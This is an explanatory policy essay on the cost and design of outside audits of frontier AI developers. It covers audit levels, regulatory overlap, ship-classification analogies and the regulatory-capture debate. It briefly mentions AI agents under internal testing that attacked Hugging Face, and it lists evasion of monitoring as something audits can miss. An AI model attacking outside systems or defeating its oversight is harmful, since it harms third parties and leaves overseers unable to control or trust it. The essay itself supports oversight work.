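A lab that shares an incident report still decides what goes into it. An outside auditor can look for what the lab left out, if the lab opens enough of its systems and records. Six American companies have promised the White House that they will hire such an auditor by December 31, 2026, and the EU's code of practice already contains a similar provision. The cost will depend on how deep the audits go and on whether one audit can satisfy several authorities.

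### What an auditor examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed plan. It defines an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with access to non-public information. Some of the contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that could do the auditing, so they have an interest in demand for it.

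Under the plan, auditors would examine the whole company, including its models and the software around them, its computing hardware and what it is used for, and how the company makes decisions about safety. A correct report on one model can still mislead, because a lab may protect its public product well while its staff use a version with more permissions and fewer safeguards. It may also loosen a filter the week after the audit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested internally, so an auditor who had looked only at OpenAI's public products would have missed the problem.

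Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit:

| Level | Length | What the auditor works from | What the auditor can still miss | Rough price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, the company's own statements | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
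| 2 (moderate) | Months | Deeper access, test logs, staff interviews, reruns of some company tests | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Several years | Full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody knows about | Several million dollars a year |

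As of January 2026, audits in practice had reached level 1 at best. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if companies and governments invested soon.

Brundage and colleagues call their audit prices loose estimates with very high uncertainty, and the lower ones may already be out of date. METR's Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 of computing alone, as much as their estimate for a whole level-1 audit. They expect automation and reusable infrastructure to reduce costs, but add that auditors may need more computing as the stakes rise, which could cancel the saving. For example, a hypothetical audit might cost $600,000 in staff time and $400,000 in computing. If automation halved the staff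 time but the auditor doubled the computing to read more transcripts, the price would rise from $1 million to $1.1 million.

Frequent releases also raise audit costs. A lab that bought a $450,000 audit for each of four releases a year would spend $1.8 million. But governance and security change slowly, and Brundage and colleagues suggest examining them only once or twice a year. If these areas made up 40% of the work and the auditor checked them once a year, the total would fall by 30%, to $1.26 million.

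### Audit fees and training costs

These fees are small compared with what the largest developers spend. Stanford's *AI Index Report* (2024) estimated the computing cost of training at about $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A $600,000 audit would have added 0.8% to that cost for GPT-4 and 0.3% for Gemini Ultra. Spending has grown enormously since then. At Anthropic's rate of spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a $5 million audit would equal about one dollar in every 8,000.

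Audits add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. A level-1 audit would have added 5% to 11% to that figure, and a level-2 audit at least 18%.

Waiting for an audit may cost a large developer more than the auditor's fee. An audit that begins when training ends could delay a release for weeks. An auditor who has already examined the company's security and governance has less to do during those weeks.

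Auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. Apollo Research, for example, had 15 to 20 staff. If six companies hire from this group by the same date, prices may rise even while each auditor gets faster, so the rise would not show whether auditors were learning.

### Four sets of duties

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk." The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). A developer that follows the EU's voluntary code of practice is presumed to comply with the Act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of their duties apply only to companies with over $500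 million in annual revenue.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026. It calls for internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed on its first deadlines in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them, and none is for finishing an audit. By December 31, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a first compliance meeting of the board committee.

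Leaving aside incident reporting, the main duties compare as follows:

| | EU Act and code | California | New York | White House Accord | Can one document serve several? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes, sent to the EU AI Office | Yes, published | Yes, published | Timetable and minimum standards for controls | **Yes**, with additions for the EU |
| Report on each new model | Yes, sent before release | Yes, published | Yes, published | No | **Mostly**; the EU report needs more detail |
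| Outside assessment | Yes, with exceptions | No, but large developers disclose any they use | Much as in California | Yes | **Yes**, one audit for the EU and the Accord |
| Internal oversight | Named responsibilities for risk | Described in the framework | Described in the framework | Internal team and board committee | **Partly**; the committee is extra |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None | |
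| In force | Since August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | First deadlines in December 2026 | |

Most of the overlap between the rules is in documentation. Only the EU code and the Accord call for outside assessors. A developer that writes one framework and buys one audit can therefore avoid much of the duplication without any new agreement between governments.

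The definitions still differ. California's law concerns catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The EU code also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI no longer tracks under its own framework. A single document for both has to include everything either requires. Adding a chapter costs little, but adding a new test for every model costs considerably more.

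The Accord's main weakness is enforcement. Five of the six companies in the Accord also signed an earlier set of voluntary commitments, which the White House obtained in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on protecting model weights.

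The scores count only what companies disclosed, so a zero may mean that a company kept its security measures private. This uncertainty reflects a flaw in the 2023 commitments, which gave nobody the job of checking. The Accord's outside auditors could do that job, but only if the companies let them publish enough for others to judge.

### How fixed costs fall on small developers

Writing a framework costs roughly the same whether a company has 50 customers or 50 million. If all these duties cost $3 million a year, they would take up 0.006% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, 0.6% at one that earns $500 million, and 15% at one that earns $20 million.

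The best official cost estimates are for other kinds of regulation. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a €170,000 system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. That is more than the cost of a single €170,000 product, but a company with fifty products would pay at most €6,600 per product.

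Financial audits show a similar pattern. The Accord's combination of internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee resembles American rules for listed companies, which Congress tightened in 2002. GAO reported in 2006 that the smallest companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while the largest paid $0.13. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted small companies from having an auditor assess their internal controls.

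Exemptions like that one change which firms carry the heaviest burden. Trebbi and Zhang (2022), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, used occupational data to estimate the share of employers' wage spending that goes to compliance. The average was 1.34%, and the share peaked at workplaces with about 500 employees. The smallest firms probably spend a smaller share than the simple arithmetic implies because many rules don't apply to them.

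California and New York similarly spare most startups. The cost there would weigh most on a company just above the $500 million threshold, but even for that company $3 million would hardly be a barrier. The EU's threshold depends on computing alone, so smaller companies will cross it as computing gets cheaper, unless the Commission uses its power to raise the threshold.

Computing thresholds are also a poor measure of danger. Brundage and colleagues note that early rules focused on the first stage of training, while later training and the computing used to run a model have become more important. They suggest letting technically skilled regulators grant quick exemptions. This would help developers of large but harmless models, but it would also give companies something to lobby for.

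### Ship classification societies

In shipping, one inspection has long been able to serve several parties. Ship classification societies, such as the American Bureau of Shipping, which coordinated inspections of the Liberty ships, publish technical rules for hulls and machinery. They also check a ship's design and survey the ship during construction and regularly afterward. Insurers usually insist on a society's certificate. More than 100 governments also authorize societies to do the safety inspections that international treaties require, so a single surveyor's visit can satisfy an owner, an insurer and a government.

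The societies also accept some of each other's work. Since 2009, EU law has required the societies it recognizes to agree on when they will accept each other's certificates for equipment and materials. A valve manufacturer can then get one certificate instead of a dozen. But the law requires the societies to use the most demanding standard as the reference, so avoiding duplication can mean a stricter test for everyone.

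Mutual recognition of AI audits would involve the same choice. Suppose four authorities each require a $1 million audit, and 60% of the work is common to all of them. Four separate audits would cost $4 million. If the authorities accepted one another's results for the common part, the developer would pay for one full audit and three additions of $400,000, or $2.2 million, a saving of 45%. If they instead created a single audit that covered everything, a developer that answers to only one authority would pay $2.2 million, rather than the $1 million it would pay under mutual recognition.

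Governments may refuse to accept each other's most expensive audits. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, about 30 countries accept each other's security certificates for computer products, but since 2014 they have generally done so only at the lower levels of assurance. A country might likewise accept a foreign level-1 audit but insist on its own inspectors at level 4, when it suspects a company of hiding something.

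### When the inspected party pays

London insurers started the first ship register in the 1760s to find out which ships were sound, and they paid for it themselves. Shipowners who disliked its grades started a rival in 1799. The two merged in 1834 into what is now Lloyd's Register. Today the shipowner pays the society that inspects the ship, and can switch to another if the first demands too many repairs.

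The tanker *Erika* had valid certificates from the Italian classification society RINA when it broke apart off Brittany in December 1999. French courts later convicted RINA of negligence. In 2002 the *Prestige*, which the American Bureau of Shipping had certified, sank off Spain. Spain sued the Bureau in New York and lost. These cases show why a certificate needs some independent check, though they don't prove that the fees influenced the surveyors.

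Shipping has added several safeguards against leniency by classification societies, the organizations that certify ships. When an owner changes societies, the leading societies require the new one to make sure the owner completes any overdue repairs the old one ordered. Government inspectors in European ports keep a public record of how each society's ships perform, and ships certified by societies with good records can expect fewer inspections. A lenient society therefore risks delaying its customers' ships with extra inspections.

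The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers made all the changes together, so the improvement can't be credited to payment alone.

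Brundage and colleagues warn that AI auditors who compete for clients could start approving companies without proper scrutiny. They list insurers, regulators and an industry levy as other possible sources of funding but don't choose among them. A levy would be cheap. Level-3 audits of six companies at $5 million each would cost $30 million a year, under 0.1% of Anthropic's computing budget alone.

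Changing who pays auditors would solve only part of the problem. An auditor that takes no fee can still depend on a lab for access, as METR did at OpenAI. Assigning auditors at random would reduce that dependence too, since the lab would no longer choose which auditors get access.

### The dispute over regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a prominent advocate of common rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" on safety. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of frontier development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the plan would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a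 new model can help develop the next, and would let the government block training or releases.

The case for a legal minimum is that, without one, a careful company has to fund its safety work and also loses customers to faster rivals. Anthropic recently delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Without a common rule, every competitor can use that time to catch up. A legal minimum would also limit how far OpenAI and Google DeepMind could reduce their safety measures under the clauses that let them do less if rivals do less.

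Amodei also describes a "Race to the Top," in which companies copy one another's responsible practices to attract staff and customers. This probably works best for practices that recruits can see and rivals can easily copy, and is less likely to make a competitor give up weeks of progress.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, and said the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

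Sacks is right about audits and risk assessments, whose cost depends little on a company's size. If a law had no threshold, a $300,000 audit could be the largest expense of a small model. Thresholds in existing rules can prevent this. California and New York set revenue limits, and under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as a new provider only if it uses more than about a third of the computing that trained the original. Few custom models come close to that. The exemption carries some risk, because a small change to a freely available model can remove its safeguards.

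The proposed wait is not a fixed cost, because a company with more customers and more computing power loses more from each day of delay. If it applied only to the strongest models, it would mainly slow the leading labs rather than protect them. A power to block training could help incumbents more, since an established lab can keep selling its current model while it waits for permission, but a startup may have nothing to sell.

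Some critics want regulation but distrust the companies proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Their objection applies to the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning. Companies that write a standard can require what they already do, which adds nothing to their own costs but gives everyone else a new requirement.

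Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation would improve safety and save money, because good records help a company defend itself in court. American judges can already hold a company to reasonable practice even when its whole industry does less. In a 1932 case, a tugboat owner was held liable for lacking a working radio, although most tugs had none. The argument for documentation is plausible, but it relies on comparisons with other industries and gives no figures for the savings. Even well-meant rules can also reward paperwork. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan before the Fukushima accident, where serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance.

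In a level 1 audit, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. A law that required only "an audit" would encourage companies to buy this kind, which reveals the least about their actual practice. In a level 2 audit, which might cost a further $400,000 to $700,000, the auditor reruns some of the company's tests and asks its staff whether they followed the written procedure.
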